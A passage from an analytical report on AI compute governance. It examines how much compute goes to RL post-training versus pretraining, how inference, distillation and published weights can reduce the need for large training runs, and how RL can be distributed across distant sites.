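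Xiaomi pretrained Pro on 30 trillion tokens and Flash on 48 trillion, which comes to about 7.6 × 10^24 and 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP. At the cost per FLOP that DeepSeek reported for V3, this would have cost about $12 million for Pro and $7 million for Flash, so RL cost about 21 percent as much as pretraining for Pro and 13 percent for Flash. These percentages would be higher if Xiaomi had cheaper computing than DeepSeek. They would be lower if the estimate included the training Xiaomi did between pretraining and RL, and lower still if measured in FLOP, because RL has lower utilisation.

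| Model | Released | Post-training compute relative to pretraining | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 0.2% | Published chip-hours |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | About 5% | Published chip-hours |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | 2025 | Under 1% | FLOP, estimated from published chip-hours |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | Under 5% | Analysts' estimate |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | About 100% | Company's chart |
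| Composer 1.5 | February 2026 | Over 100% | Company's claim, second-hand |
| Composer 2.5 | May 2026 | Nearly 600%, including continued pretraining | Company's chart |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | October 2026 | About 20% | Published cost of RL, estimated cost of pretraining |

Epoch AI's forecast was about right for xAI but wrong for Xiaomi, whose RL budget is tiny compared with the largest training runs. Cursor's ratios are a poor guide to what a general-purpose laboratory does, because it makes specialised coding models and has built on another company's base model. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* recommends that developers report total FLOP and how it divides between generation, learning and feedback, which would make comparisons easier.

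### What share would be best?

If the actual shares are mostly secret, one can instead ask what share a developer should choose. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* studies this with chess, because repeating the whole training process many times with large language models would cost too much. The researchers pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion weights on records of human games, fine-tuned them on written-out lines of play, and then trained them on chess puzzles with GRPO. A model earned a reward only if it found every move of the solution. The researchers tested 36 combinations across four model sizes, starting RL at different points in pretraining, to find which split of each total budget produced the best score.

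With a small budget it was best to spend almost everything on pretraining. As the budget grew, so did the best share for RL, from 5 to 32 percent for the model with 20 million weights. The researchers then fitted a formula to the results:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C_RL − log₁₀ C_ref)

R is the fraction of puzzles that the model solves in a single try. L is the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the base model predicts moves. N is the number of weights, and T is the number of pretraining tokens. C_RL is the compute used for RL, and C_ref is a fixed reference amount. A lower pretraining loss raises R at every level of RL compute, and more pretraining tokens increase g, the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute. When the researchers used the formula to simulate budgets of up to 10^21 FLOP, the best share of compute to devote to RL rose from about 20 percent with a 50-million-weight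 model to 28 percent with a 680-million-weight one.

There are several reasons not to extend this line to frontier models. The largest simulated budget is about 3,000 times smaller than the compute used to pretrain DeepSeek-V3. The formula also assumes that every tenfold increase in RL compute brings the same gain, although it approximates part of an S-shaped curve that eventually flattens. Because the formula includes diminishing returns for pretraining but not for RL, some of the rise in RL's share probably comes from the formula itself. The best split also depends on how the model is scored. When the larger models had 16 tries at each puzzle, RL barely helped and more pretraining was often the better use of compute. The researchers repeated part of the work with a billion-weight language model trained largely on mathematical text. Pretraining loss again predicted performance after RL,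 which is encouraging, but this experiment didn't look for the best split.

A theoretical study from November 2026 suggests that the trend might reverse. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (Patel, Confavreux and colleagues, 2026) calculates the best split of compute between pretraining, fine-tuning on examples and RL for very simple single-layer networks. Pretraining took the largest share. As the compute budget grew, the best share for RL first rose and then fell, apparently because longer fine-tuning made the later RL more effective. Noisier examples made fine-tuning less useful and shifted the best split back towards RL.

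Single-layer networks are even less like a frontier model than a small chess-playing model is, so this result is a reason not to extrapolate, but it is no better as a forecast than the chess result. In the Google DeepMind paper *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) observe that RL still lacks a guiding principle for predictable scaling. Their own scaling laws did predict results for training jobs up to 100 times larger, but the tests covered two video games.

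### Does more RL keep paying off?

Ord argues that RL's rapid growth could not continue for long, because each further gain requires too much compute. The argument begins with two charts that OpenAI published when it announced o1. Both plot accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, against compute on a logarithmic axis, one for RL training and the other for inference. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised accuracy from about 20 to 80 percent. The same increase in RL compute raised it from about 33 to 66 percent, roughly half the gain.

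Because performance rises half as steeply with RL as with inference on a logarithmic axis, Ord concludes that matching the gain from 100 times more inference takes 10,000 (100 × 100) times more RL. OpenAI's chart for o3 fits this fairly well, with accuracy rising from about 26 to 88 percent over a 10,000-fold increase in RL. By the same rule, ten times more RL should be worth about three times more inference, and Ord found that o1 did need about three times as many tokens as o3 to do equally well. The gap between o3 and GPT-5 was similar, but that supports the rule only if OpenAI had again increased RL tenfold.

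Poor returns didn't matter much while RL was cheap. In Ord's example, when RL costs 1 percent as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL raises the total cost of training by 9 percent. Once RL costs as much as pretraining, the next tenfold increase makes training 5.5 times as expensive. Ord expected perhaps one or two more jumps from RL, with most later gains coming from longer computation when models are used. He notes that frontier developers already spend more on deploying their models than they did on training them.

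Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply from February, agrees that extra inference is often the more efficient way to improve on tasks a model can already do, and that RL helps largely by making longer outputs useful. It mainly objects to the figure of 10,000, which comes from a few points on charts with no numbers on their compute axes.

RL methods have also improved. In one study that Epoch AI cites, a newer method gained more than twice as much as GRPO from each increase in compute, although at a much smaller scale than o1. If OpenAI's RL curve became twice as steep, RL would scale as well as inference, and the 10,000 in Ord's calculation would fall to 100. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient at the time of o1 and o3, when RL was a small part of the cost.

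The reply also disputes that heavy inference remains expensive. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Each token cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls five- to tenfold a year, with the caveat that small models trained to imitate larger ones may look better on benchmarks than they are.

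Epoch AI is right that the 10,000 figure is unreliable, but Ord's point about cost doesn't depend on it. A stage that already takes half the budget can't grow tenfold without multiplying the budget. Falling prices help people who want last year's capabilities more than a company trying to exceed this year's. Models have improved a good deal since both pieces appeared, and outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from RL. The disagreement matters less for the chips than one might expect, because a large part of the compute goes into generating text whether developers put it into RL or into longer answers.

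### Most research computing is outside the final run

All of these shares concern the final training run, which produces the released model. Denain and Wu estimate that such runs, including pretraining and post-training, accounted for only 9.6 percent of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. The figure was 22.6 percent for MiniMax and 12.3 percent for Z.ai, both Chinese companies. The rest of the spending went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models the companies never released.

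The OpenAI figure is based on roughly $500 million for final runs out of $5 billion in total spending. MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their totals, $141 million and $216 million over periods of a year, when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the two companies' final runs from the models' FLOP, using assumed ranges for utilisation and the rental price of chips. The margins of error are wide. About 40 percent of MiniMax's final-run spending comes from a video model that could have cost between $5 million and $51 million, and without it final runs drop to about 12 percent of the company's total. These percentages are shares of spending, and final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP because research tends to use chips less efficiently.

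Even so, the training run for a released model is a small part of what a developer's chips do. Each percentage covers every model the company released over about a year, so a single run's share is smaller still. Its size may not distinguish it from an experiment, either. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, individual test runs in research on scaling RL can take 10,000 to 100,000 chip-hours. The upper end is close to the whole RL stage of Olmo 3.1 Think, an openly documented model, which took four weeks on 200 chips.

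A company's largest training run can also shrink while its computing grows, so the size of that run can be a misleading measure of the company's progress. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model. Over the same period, OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion to $9 billion a year.

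Some of the computation behind a model doesn't appear in its developer's budget. Denain and Wu mention Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude to train on them. Anthropic's chips generated those answers as part of its ordinary service to customers.

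## Can these methods do without a large pretraining run?

Every reasoning model described so far started from a pretrained base model. DeepSeek built R1 on V3, and Cursor built Composer 2.5 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. If RL, synthetic data and test-time compute work well only on top of a strong base, then a large run still has to happen somewhere, and monitors of large sites have a chance of finding it. But a company can build on a run that another company paid for, and that run may have ended long before.

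### More inference at deployment

*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), by Toby Ord, considers what would happen if pretraining grew slowly or not at all and developers put most of their additional compute into inference. Forethought, a research institute, published the essay in early 2025, and Ord revised it that October for the GovAI report. The consequences depend on whether the extra inference happens after a model's release or during its training.

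Suppose first that it happens after release. Base models stay at about the level of GPT-4 (GPT-5 in the later version), and people get better results by letting them compute for longer. The Forethought essay has a rule of thumb for this, in which an order of magnitude is a factor of ten:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pretraining + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

A model trained with 10^24 FLOP and given 10,000 times its usual inference would then perform like one trained with 10^26.8 FLOP, which Ord rounds to 10^27. This would be a serious problem for single-site detection. At 40 percent utilisation, a thousand H100s can perform 10^24 operations in about a month, and they fit in a site far smaller than the ones Epoch AI tracks. The inference could also be spread across many sites.

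However, a developer pays for training once but pays for inference every time the model is used. If each task takes 100 times as much inference, the same chips can run only 1 percent as many copies of the model. This may not matter to someone with a few valuable problems, but a company with millions of customers can afford much less extra inference per task. Ord points out that a developer with a single question could generate trillions of tokens before the cost became noticeable compared with the cost of pretraining.

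Ord also acknowledged that inference methods often hit a plateau, beyond which more computation doesn't help. But the plateau can move. OpenAI had shown that o3 was still improving when it used 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model.

### More inference during training

Developers can also use the extra inference to make better models. The simpler way is to have a reasoning model write large amounts of good training data, such as proofs and programs that a computer can check, and then pretrain a new base model on it. If a shortage of good text is limiting pretraining, developers would then return to large pretraining runs, and monitors would have as much to look for as before.

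The more radical approach is iterated distillation and amplification. A developer improves a model's answers by letting it reason at length (amplification), then trains a successor to give the same answers without the reasoning (distillation). When the successor reasons at length, its answers are better still, and they become the training data for the next model.

DeepMind used this loop in 2017 for AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays Go. Its neural network estimated, from a board position, which moves a skilled player would choose and who would win. The weights were random at the start, so the first estimates were worthless. A search procedure amplified the network by running it thousands of times to explore possible moves and replies, and so found better moves than the network suggested alone. The program played 25,000 games against itself this way. DeepMind then trained the network to predict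 the moves that the search had favoured and the results of the games. The improved network guided the search in the next 25,000 games, and the process repeated for about 1,160 rounds, or 29 million games in total.

After 36 hours, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100 games to none. It stopped improving after 40 days, with an Elo rating of 5,185, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players. Without the search, the final network was rated 3,055, about the level of a human professional. A lead of 400 Elo points gives the stronger player odds of winning of roughly ten to one, so the 2,130 points added by the search give odds of more than 100,000 to one. The network had learned a great deal from the search, but the program's superhuman play still depended on heavy computation at every move.

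AlphaGo Zero needed no pretraining. One player wins every game of Go, so even random play produces something to learn from. But a language model with random weights would write noise, which would almost never contain a correct answer to learn from. Ord's loop for language models therefore starts from something like GPT-4o. If the loop worked, it could replace the second and third large pretraining runs, but the first would still be necessary.

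Ord lists several ways the method could fail: the gains could run out after a few rounds, each successor might have to be larger than the last, or the engineering could take years. The GovAI version adds that nobody had yet seen a laboratory use it successfully on language models. DeepSeek did something close to one round of it when it fine-tuned on the best answers of a model that had already been through RL. However, DeepSeek's aim was to teach long reasoning, which Ord's loop tries to make unnecessary. Outsiders might not learn of a success for some time, because a company could keep the improved models for its own use.

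### What a factor of ten in training costs

Ord's first scenario depends on how much inference it takes to make up for less training. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) estimates this from public data. Ruiloba Portilla did the work during a fellowship with the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has proposed an international agreement based on limits to training compute.

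The benchmark results and the number of tokens each model produced come from the testing company Artificial Analysis, and the estimates of training compute come mostly from Epoch AI. The main comparison uses four benchmarks, covering science, mathematics, expert knowledge and reasoning over long documents. Ruiloba Portilla sorted the results into eight bands by tokens used and into further bands by training compute, from 10^22 to 10^27 FLOP, then averaged the ten best scores in each combination of bands.

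Scores rose with the number of tokens and then flattened. Models with more training compute scored higher at every token budget. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that a developer who uses a tenth of the training compute needs about 10^1.4, or 25, times as many inference tokens to get the same score. This is almost exactly the inverse of Ord's rule of thumb, since 1/0.7 is about 1.4. Ord and Ruiloba Portilla therefore agree on the rate at which inference can replace training compute, but differ on how far a developer can take the substitution. Ord's example needs the rate to hold over a 10,000-fold increase in inference, and the flattening curves suggest that it usually stops holding earlier.

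The worked example gives a somewhat better rate. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, models trained with about 10^25 FLOP reached 70 percent with 111,300 tokens. Models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million, or 14 times (10^1.16) as many. A range of 14 to 25 therefore seems safer than a single number.

Tokens are also an imperfect measure of computation, because a smaller model uses less computation per token. If both models were pretrained at the standard ratio of about 20 tokens per weight, the larger would have about 290 billion weights and the smaller about 91 billion. The token counts are totals for all 198 benchmark questions, so if the testers asked each question once, the larger model used roughly 560 tokens per question and the smaller roughly 8,100. At two FLOP per weight per token, that is about 3 × 10^14 FLOP per question for the larger model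 and 1.5 × 10^15 for the smaller. The smaller model's answers are therefore 14 times as long but take only four to five times as much computation.

Training the smaller model took 9 × 10^24 fewer FLOP, but it uses about 1.2 × 10^15 more FLOP to answer each question. Its developer therefore uses less compute overall until the model has answered nearly eight billion questions. A company with a popular chatbot would reach that number quickly, but a laboratory or a government agency with a few thousand hard problems never would. A smaller training run therefore makes the most economic sense for developers with few users, who are also harder to notice.

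Longer reasoning is a weaker substitute for training compute on hard tasks. OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, on the same day, and the larger had taken nine times as much compute to train. It scored higher at every setting of reasoning effort. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it also gained about five times as much from each additional token. On tau2-bench, which is easier, the smaller model gained more per token. These per-token gains are estimated from only two settings per model. Longer reasoning can help a small model match a larger one on tasks it can nearly do already, but governments are seldom worried about those tasks.

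There are good reasons to be cautious about all of these numbers. The training compute figures for most closed models are estimates, and the data are too sparse to show whether the exchange rate is changing. The benchmarks favour science and problems with checkable answers. Ruiloba Portilla didn't study repeated sampling, in which a model makes many attempts and a program picks the best, so the analysis leaves out one of the main ways to use a large inference budget. Comparing different models is also difficult because those with more training compute tend to be newer and to have had better RL, which may explain some of the advantage that seems to come from their training compute.

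*Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (Eliassi-Rad, 2026) found a different relationship in a more controlled experiment, which gave the distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 arithmetic and algorithmic problems of increasing size. Larger models could solve larger problems, with diminishing returns, but they did not need systematically fewer tokens to do it. This limits how far inference can replace training on such problems, since a small model that thinks for longer still fails once the problem gets too large for it.

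Developers who expect to use a lot of inference may want a different kind of pretraining run. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) compares models on equal inference budgets, so smaller models get more attempts at each problem. On that comparison, it is better to train a smaller model on more text than the standard recipe recommends. Ruiloba Portilla found that developers have been moving that way, with models shrinking by about 42 percent a year relative to the size the recipe would suggest. Such a run still uses the training budget, but with more tokens and fewer weights, and the cluster doing it looks much the same from outside.

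Ruiloba Portilla is more guarded about the synthetic-data loop. Smaller models make it cheaper to generate data, and the cost of reaching a given score on Artificial Analysis's combined index has been falling by a median factor of 73 a year, though other ways of averaging the same data give factors from 27 to 32,000. A developer who wanted to run the loop could therefore afford it. The data can't show whether anyone is doing so, because companies also have a commercial reason to want small, cheap models, and the trend would look the same without the loop.

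### Models that keep improving past their training budgets

Tillman (2026) argues in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* that the plateaus in older data are a poor guide to current models. Suppose a developer trains a model with RL on reasoning of up to 100,000 tokens. If the model gets no better beyond 100,000 tokens when people use it, the training budget for each task has limited the amount of useful test-time compute. Tillman thinks o1 and R1 had this limit. If the model instead keeps improving at a million tokens, or a billion, Tillman calls this compute extrapolation.

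To measure this, Tillman defines N as the amount of compute per task below which 99 percent of the training compute was spent, so that a few unusually long tasks don't distort the result. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which improvement stops, and the slope is how steep the improvement is beyond N compared with what the earlier curve would predict. Tillman believes that laboratories began to master improvement beyond N only in the past year, perhaps only in some fields, and that it is easier in mathematics and cybersecurity, where a model can check whether it is making progress. In many cases there may be no ceiling, or one at a thousand or a million times N.

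Only the developers know N, so outsiders can't test the claim directly. They can check whether newer models make better use of very large token budgets. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) did this in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), which tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five benchmarks and added earlier results from two cybersecurity tests. On FrontierMath, raising the budget from one million to ten million tokens raised scores by about 12 percentage points on average. The two oldest models' scores levelled off early, while the later models' scores generally kept rising. On HealthBench, a medical test, every model's score levelled off within 16,000 tokens.

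AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that about 8 percent of the tasks in one cybersecurity suite took models at least ten million tokens to solve. With a budget of 2.5 million tokens, one recent model could reliably do cybersecurity tasks that take a skilled person about 40 minutes, and with 50 million it could do tasks that take about four hours.

These findings fit Tillman's account, but they don't show that inference can replace training. AISI found that the tokens a task requires rise roughly in line with the time a person would need, from thousands for a minute's work to millions for an hour's and billions for a week's. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* warns against confusing this with using more tokens on the same task. A model that uses a billion tokens to do several weeks of programming may need that many only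 because the task is large. If newer models gain the most from extra tokens, as McFadyen and colleagues found, a large inference budget is more useful to whoever has the best model, and so adds to the advantage of a large training run.

OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, is the best example so far of what a short burst of inference can do. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how about 10,000 agents, working in parallel and exchanging messages, took about 88 hours to prove that a smoothly moving fluid, under a smooth outside force, can reach unlimited speeds in a finite time. A group of nearly 100 agents had already settled a related question about fluids without viscosity in roughly 50 hours, and OpenAI's staff passed that result on to the others.

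The agents working on Navier–Stokes wrote about 130 billion tokens. OpenAI hasn't disclosed the size of the model, but even if it had a trillion active weights, writing that many tokens would take about 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP, less than 1 percent of the Llama 3 run. At 5 percent utilisation, that would occupy about 16,000 H100s for the 88 hours. Meta used a similar number of chips for 54 days. The estimate leaves out the compute used to read messages and documents, which could be considerable. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's executives said the work cost "millions of dollars". The software developer Simon Willison calculated that all 300 billion tokens the agents wrote, including those on other problems, would have cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra.

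A monitor watching for months of steady, heavy power use would have had little chance of noticing four days of inference. But the inference ran on an internal OpenAI model that was well ahead of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI was still training the model at the time and switched the agents to a newer version partway through. The company decided to make the attempt partly because the model had done so much better than its predecessors. It gave no results for an older model with the same number of agents, so outsiders can't tell how much the 10,000 agents contributed and how much the model did. Still, the example doesn't support the idea that a weak model could have done it with enough inference.

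### Starting from published weights

A developer can avoid pretraining by downloading a base model that someone else has released. Cursor did this with Kimi K2.5, and Nvidia with Llama. In both cases another company did the large run, and in Cursor's case it did so in another country. Someone who inspected only Cursor's chips, however thoroughly, would find no record of the original pretraining.

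How much this saves depends on how much more training the developer does. Cursor got Moonshot's pretraining for free, but it then apparently used several times as much compute on its own training, including some continued pretraining, so it still needed a lot of hardware. A less ambitious developer could stop much sooner. Xiaomi's RL stage for MiMo-V2.6-Pro cost $2.6 million, which many companies, universities and government agencies could afford.

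Ord thought that heavy use of inference would make open-weight models somewhat less important, because anyone who downloads one still has to pay to run it. That is true for a business with many customers, but as the GovAI report notes about stolen weights, someone who wants excellent performance on only a few tasks, such as finding out how to make a weapon, can afford a lot of inference on each. Better test-time methods therefore make more models good enough for such tasks, including models that are already public.

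The best open-weight models have been some months behind the strongest closed ones, so a developer that starts from published weights isn't yet a candidate to have the most capable model in the world. The lag is less reassuring if a monitor wants to prevent developers from reaching a fixed level of ability, such as being able to break into well-defended computer networks, because it only postpones the day when they can do so without a large run.

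### Learning from a rival's answers

Distillation is another way to benefit from another company's pretraining. The developer sends questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers, without obtaining the stronger model's weights. Most of the inference runs in that company's data centres, mixed in with ordinary customer traffic. The developer uses its own chips mainly for fine-tuning on a fairly small dataset.

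Distillation has become a dispute between governments. In February 2026, as Just Security recounts, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using over 24,000 fake accounts to extract answers from Claude in more than 16 million exchanges. OpenAI made similar accusations against DeepSeek. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to Anthropic's three. The agencies said the six companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. They accepted that distillation is a legitimate research technique, but objected that the companies had broken the American developers' terms of use on an industrial scale and had made distillation "the core—not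 merely a supplement" of their strategy.

China's commerce ministry rejected the accusations the next day as groundless and without legal basis. A spokesperson called distillation a neutral and common practice and said that some American companies have disclosed distilling large numbers of Chinese models, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry accused the United States of double standards and of trying to preserve a monopoly in computing power. A foreign ministry spokesperson, who had not read the American reports, attributed China's progress to self-reliance and open cooperation, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026).

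The two sides disagree about whether the companies did anything wrong, and neither Chinese statement discusses what any particular company did. For detection, the more important question is how far distillation can replace pretraining. DeepSeek pretrained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. Even if a company had extracted 100 billion tokens from American models, that would be less than 1 percent of that amount. Such data could be very valuable in post-training, where DeepSeek used only about 800,000 samples to fine-tune R1, but they can't have been most of the base model's training data. Pretraining also accounted for nearly all the chip-hours DeepSeek reported for V3. So even if the American accusations are entirely correct, distillation shortened the later stages of development but did not replace the large pretraining run.

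A company could combine the two shortcuts by fine-tuning a published base model on a rival's answers, and would then need no large run of its own. DeepSeek's six distilled models show that this works, although the teacher was DeepSeek's own model.

It is less clear how close a distilled model can get to the original. Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) describes an April memorandum in which Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, concedes that distilled models are similar to the American ones and cheaper, but lack their full capabilities. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) adds that Kratsios doubted whether their abilities would last as American companies got better at blocking distillation. Kratsios was arguing a case and did not quantify the gap. A simpler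 reason to expect a gap is that a developer can only copy a model that is already available to customers. The strongest models may still be inside the laboratories, as the one that solved Navier–Stokes was.

### Which developers still need the run

A developer can't build the world's most capable model by copying. It needs a base model at least about as good as its rivals', and since the leading companies don't publish theirs, it has to pretrain one. But it doesn't need a new base for every product. If Kourabi and Patel are right that OpenAI got 18 months of progress from the GPT-4o base, a monitor who missed that one run would have had no other chance in that period, even though OpenAI's models improved enormously. A company that already has a strong base could go for some time without doing anything that looks like traditional pretraining.

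Developers that can accept being some months behind can start from published weights instead of doing a large pretraining run, then add their own RL and train on the answers of any stronger models they can access. Someone with a small number of hard problems may not need to train anything. Developers that lack access to good published models, or have a reason to distrust them, still have to do the large run themselves. A military, for example, might fear hidden flaws in a foreign model.

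Developers can skip a large pretraining run only because others have already done one. If every company stopped releasing weights tomorrow, the published models would gradually fall further behind the frontier, but they would remain available, and people could do more with them as RL and inference improved. An agreement to halt large pretraining runs would face the same problem, because it would not affect base models already in circulation.

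## Why can reinforcement learning be spread over distant sites?

A developer that starts from a published base model still needs chips for reinforcement learning (RL), but many of those chips can be far from the rest. Rollout workers, the chips that generate attempts at tasks, don't need to exchange anything with each other. Each one needs tasks, a fairly recent copy of the weights and a way to return the text it writes. The text of 4,096 answers of 10,000 tokens each takes up less than 200 megabytes. The weights of a 32-billion-parameter model take up 64 gigabytes, and every site needs new ones each time the trainer finishes a round of updates. A distant site's usefulness therefore depends mostly on how quickly weights can reach it and how old they can be when it uses them.

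### Generating while the weights travel

Connection speed matters a great deal if the workers wait for new weights after every batch of answers. Sending the weights takes about a second on a fast network inside a data centre. *AuroraRL* (Ruan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) puts the time to send an 8-billion-weight model over a one-gigabit line at 128 seconds, almost three times as long as its workers need to write a batch, so workers on such a line would be idle most of the time.

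Asynchronous RL can hide this delay by letting the workers carry on with slightly old weights while the network delivers the new version. If delivery takes less time than writing a batch, the chips lose hardly any time. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for other companies, describes this as a factory with two buildings that both keep running.

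Developers adopted this method to keep expensive chips busy, and Meta used it for Llama 4. The method is also practical over long distances because it tolerates slightly old weights.

### INTELLECT-2

In 2025 Prime Intellect, a company that builds software for decentralised training, trained a 32-billion-weight model with the help of volunteers' machines. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the first globally distributed RL run for a model of that size. After each round the trainer, a central cluster that the company trusted, sent the new weights (62 gigabytes) to relay servers. The relays forwarded the weights in pieces, so workers could start downloading before the relays had the whole file. The worker software could run on consumer graphics cards, though some contributors had full servers of H100s. In each round the workers generated 16 answers to each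 of 256 mathematics or programming problems, and the trainer made eight updates from the 4,096 answers.

Because the workers belonged to strangers, the company had to check what they sent. Each worker recorded a short fingerprint of the model's internal state every 32 tokens. A validator then ran the finished text through the correct model and compared fingerprints. Checking the text this way is up to 100 times faster than generating it, because the chip can process all the tokens in parallel. The software also assigned the problems, so that workers couldn't choose only easy ones. A company that spread RL over its own sites could skip these safeguards.

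Sending the weights to all the workers took 14 minutes on average, at about 590 megabits a second. In the main run, which asked for long answers, collecting enough verified text for a batch took another 29 minutes. The total of 43 minutes is about two of the trainer's 21-minute rounds, which fits the team's decision to train on answers generated with weights two rounds old. On that schedule, the trainer rarely had to wait.

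Generation used about 4.5 times as many FLOP as training, so volunteers did more than four fifths of the arithmetic. Jaghouar and colleagues expected that share to rise as models work on harder problems. But Federico Cassano, who led the research on Cursor's Composer 2 model, told Sequoia Capital that it is a myth that RL needs far more inference than training. Cassano blamed the impression on inefficient open-source software and said that, in theory, generation needs only a third as many chips as training.

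The formula 1/(3f) gives that third if the trainer uses every token (f = 1) and both kinds of work run at the same utilisation, which they seldom do. A ratio of 4.5 corresponds to using about 7 percent of the tokens. INTELLECT-2 threw away many answers because its workers kept generating until they had a full batch of problems with both right and wrong answers. So the disagreement is at least partly about how selective a developer is, not just about software. In Cassano's ideal case, about a quarter of the chips could be away from the trainer, whereas in INTELLECT-2 over 80 percent of the arithmetic was done away from it.

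The model improved only a little. Its score on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition rose from 76.6 for the starting model, Alibaba's QwQ-32B, to 78.8, a gain of less than one problem on a 30-problem test. The score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, rose from 66.1 to 67.8. Results on AIME 2025 and on graduate-level science questions hardly changed, and the score on an instruction-following test fell from 83.4 to 81.5. QwQ-32B had already been through a lot of RL, which the team thinks left little room for improvement. The run also ended before the model had learned to keep to a requested length of reasoning, one of its two training goals. INTELLECT-2 is good evidence that RL can be run across dispersed sites at this size, but much weaker evidence of how far such a run can improve a model.

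### How old can the weights be?

An old rollout can still be useful because a correct proof is correct whichever version of the model wrote it. But the trainer has to work out how to change the current model, and the answers came from a slightly different one. RL methods such as GRPO, which INTELLECT-2 used, deal with this through a ratio for each token:

r = probability of the token under the current model / probability under the older model

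The trainer multiplies the token's advantage (its answer's score relative to the others) by r, which is 1 if the two models are the same. RL changes a model slowly, so after a few updates most ratios are still near 1, and training on an old rollout has nearly the same effect as training on a fresh one. As a safeguard, the trainer ignores a token once r has moved more than about 20 percent from 1 in the direction of the intended change. As rollouts get older, more tokens reach this limit, so more of the text the developer generated has no effect on the model.

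Tokens from bad answers cause a worse problem. If the older model gave such a token a probability of 0.1 percent and the current one gives it 10 percent, the ratio is 100. The standard formula sets no upper limit on the ratio for these tokens, so a single one can distort the whole update. Jaghouar and colleagues found this was a major cause of their failed experiments. They capped the ratio at 4, which made training much more stable. Their 32-billion-weight models still tended to become unstable as training went on, but the researchers linked this to the models' size and to earlier RL rather than to old weights.

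INTELLECT-2's trainer did not account for all of the delay. It measured r from the model at the start of each round of updates rather than from the version that wrote the answer, so it treated answers already two rounds old as new. This shortcut is reasonable only while successive versions of the model remain very similar.

Two experiments have measured how staleness affects training, with different results. Before the main run, Jaghouar and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-weight model with delays of up to four steps, and its rewards rose as they did without delay. Ruan and colleagues trained a 4-billion-weight model for 800 steps and then tested it on AIME 2024, with 16 tries at each problem. It scored 72.8 percent with a delay of one step, 67.4 percent with two and 63.0 percent with four. On an easier mathematics test, the drop was under two percentage points.

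Ruan and colleagues presented a system that keeps the delay to one step, so they had an interest in finding that longer delays do harm. Their largest drop was also only about three problems. But they tested the finished models on new problems, which is a better measure than rewards during training. Miahi and Belilovsky cite a recommendation to stay within eight steps, but a step can mean a single update or a round of several. INTELLECT-2's two rounds contained 16 updates, so by the end of a round its trainer was using answers 23 updates old, compared with 15 for DeepSeek's R1-Zero. A delay of one or two rounds seems fairly safe. Beyond that, the harm probably depends on the model, the task and how fast the weights are changing.

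Long tasks also cause staleness. In Cursor's training, a rollout is a whole coding session that lasts five to ten minutes or more, and the trainer produces new weights every five to fifteen minutes. If a task took an hour, the weights that started it would be several versions old by the end, even if the worker were in the same room as the trainer. As developers train models on longer tasks, they have to tolerate more staleness, so the few extra minutes it takes to send weights across an ocean matter less.

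### Why most of the weights look unchanged

INTELLECT-2 sent a complete copy of the weights each time. At the same speed and two bytes per weight, a trillion weights would take more than seven hours to arrive, which is far too long if the trainer finishes a round every ten minutes. Miahi and Belilovsky avoided this delay with PULSE, a method that relies on almost all the weights staying the same from one copy to the next.

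The reason is rounding. The trainer stores each weight as a precise 32-bit number, but the model runs on a 16-bit version in a format called BF16. This format keeps only about two or three significant decimal digits, so there are gaps between the values it can represent, and the gaps are wider for larger numbers. A change to a weight w affects the rounded value only if it is bigger than roughly

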